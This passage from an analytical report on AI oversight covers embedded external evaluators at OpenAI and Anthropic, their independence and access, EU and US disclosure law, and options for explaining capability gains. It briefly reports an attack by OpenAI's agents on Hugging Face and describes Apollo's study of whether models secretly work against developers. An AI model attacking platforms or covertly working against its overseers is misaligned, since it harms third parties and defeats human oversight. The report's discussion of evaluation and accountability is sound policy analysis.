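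Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluators may do similar daily work, but bank examiners have legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and gave them access voluntarily.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture as the first embedded evaluator it named raises a question about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

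OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says that assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. Those are the materials someone would need to explain a capability jump, but OpenAI and the assessors have agreed on different questions. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

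- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some findings.

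Goodfire's work may come closest to a mechanistic explanation, because debugging a training run can involve finding out how training changed the network. But that work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, which did address the causes of progress, was separate from Anthropic's embedded-evaluator programme.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that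 no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

Old messages would be particularly useful for explaining a gain. They might show what engineers thought caused a surprising result, before the company settled on a public explanation.

Evaluators also need time. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. An evaluator trying to explain a capability jump by reviewing hundreds of small experiments would probably face the same problem.

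Relations between staff and evaluators have also become tense. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If he is right, interviews at OpenAI will be less informative, even those with employees the company has approved.

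### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the most information. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's architecture and parameter count, its training compute and time, the sources of its data, the training methods, and the reasons for the main design choices.

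The documentation that Annex XI requires still falls short of explaining how training produced a model's capabilities. A developer could write that it chose a mixture-of-experts design to make the model cheaper to run, without measuring how the design affected its scores. Annex XI doesn't require a comparison with the previous model either. Officials who had the documentation for both models could compare their compute and methods, but they would still need ablations to measure each change's contribution.

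Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. On its documentation form, they report the items in Annex XI and explain how and why they made their key training decisions. Businesses that build products on the model can receive part of this information. The public has no right to see the form, and the Act protects trade secrets that officials obtain. Developers must publish a summary of the training content, but its ranges can be too wide to reveal whether a developer used more data than before, as they were in the summary for GPT-6 Astra.

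The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can also run its own evaluation of a model and impose fines.

Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from some of the documentation, unless they have systemic risk. Constantin notes that Meta hasn't said whether it will publish the weights of Muse Wonder, which could affect what documentation it must give the AI Office. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, so a leading model would probably need full documentation even if its developer published the weights.

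Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers who release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. The largest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

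| Rule | Parameter count? | Training compute? | Training method? | Reason for a capability gain? | Do the public see the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only reasons for design choices | No |
| EU summary of training content | No | No | No | No | Yes, about data |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Yes, about use and risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | Yes, about use and risk, from 2027 |

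The American laws indirectly reveal something about compute. If a developer publishes a report because SB 53 covers its model, readers know that training took more than 10²⁶ operations, though the total could be two or fifty times that.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026, pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping that pledge, but the Accord gives nobody a legal right to an explanation of why a model improved.

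### Publishing ranges instead of exact figures

Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 69%, and the developer reveals only that it used three to five times as much training compute as it did for the previous model. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from all their models, compute would explain between 47% and 69% of the gain.

Knowing the exact ratio would still leave most of the uncertainty about compute's share, because the slope is uncertain too. Across the slopes found for smaller and larger models, that share would lie between 28% and 96% using the range for the ratio, and between 35% and 83% if the developer revealed that the ratio was exactly four.

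If the developer published a range with every release, rivals who learned the compute of a single early model could still estimate the compute of all the later ones. The developer could prevent this by widening the ranges, but readers would learn almost nothing about the share from a range of one to ten times.

### Comparing loss across companies

Pachocki proposes that developers compare their progress by perplexity and agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. He acknowledges that publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

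An auditor could compare companies' base models by testing them all on the same private text and calculating the loss per character instead of per token. The companies' existing loss figures can't be compared directly because they use different tokenizers, training data and test texts. Calculating loss per character would remove the effect of different tokenizers, but a company that had trained on more text of the same kind would still have an advantage. The measure would also miss gains from post-training and from reasoning.

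### Verifying an explanation in confidence

An auditor could check the developer's explanation and publish only a conclusion. For Model B, the auditor might report that the new reinforcement-learning tasks contributed more than the larger pre-training run, and that two full-size ablations supported this. Readers would learn the main cause without seeing the tasks.

METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is the closest existing example of such scrutiny. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 and led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has proposed a more general system of audits. MINT Lab notes that AVERI's framework defines four levels of assurance, so readers could know how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

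Someone would have to pay for the auditors, and possibly for more training runs. If the developer pays, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. Even a short conclusion would give rivals a useful hint. If two auditors disagreed about evidence that neither could publish, readers would have little basis for deciding which was right.

### Keeping a record of redactions

Developers could also record what they remove from a published report and why. California's SB 53 already requires a version of this. A company may redact trade secrets from its published documents, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows and keep the unredacted text for five years.

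The agreements with evaluators contain similar terms. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

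Such rules address a weakness in earlier reviews. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it did not examine whether the company was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

A detailed record of what was redacted could give away the secret. For example, the entry "results showing the effect of synthetic proofs on programming ability" would suggest a method to rivals and give them a reason to try it. A vaguer entry, such as "commercially sensitive training results", would be safer, but readers couldn't tell whether the missing evidence might change the conclusion. A second evaluator could read the full text and report whether the redactions were fair, though the developer would then have to trust another group with the secret.
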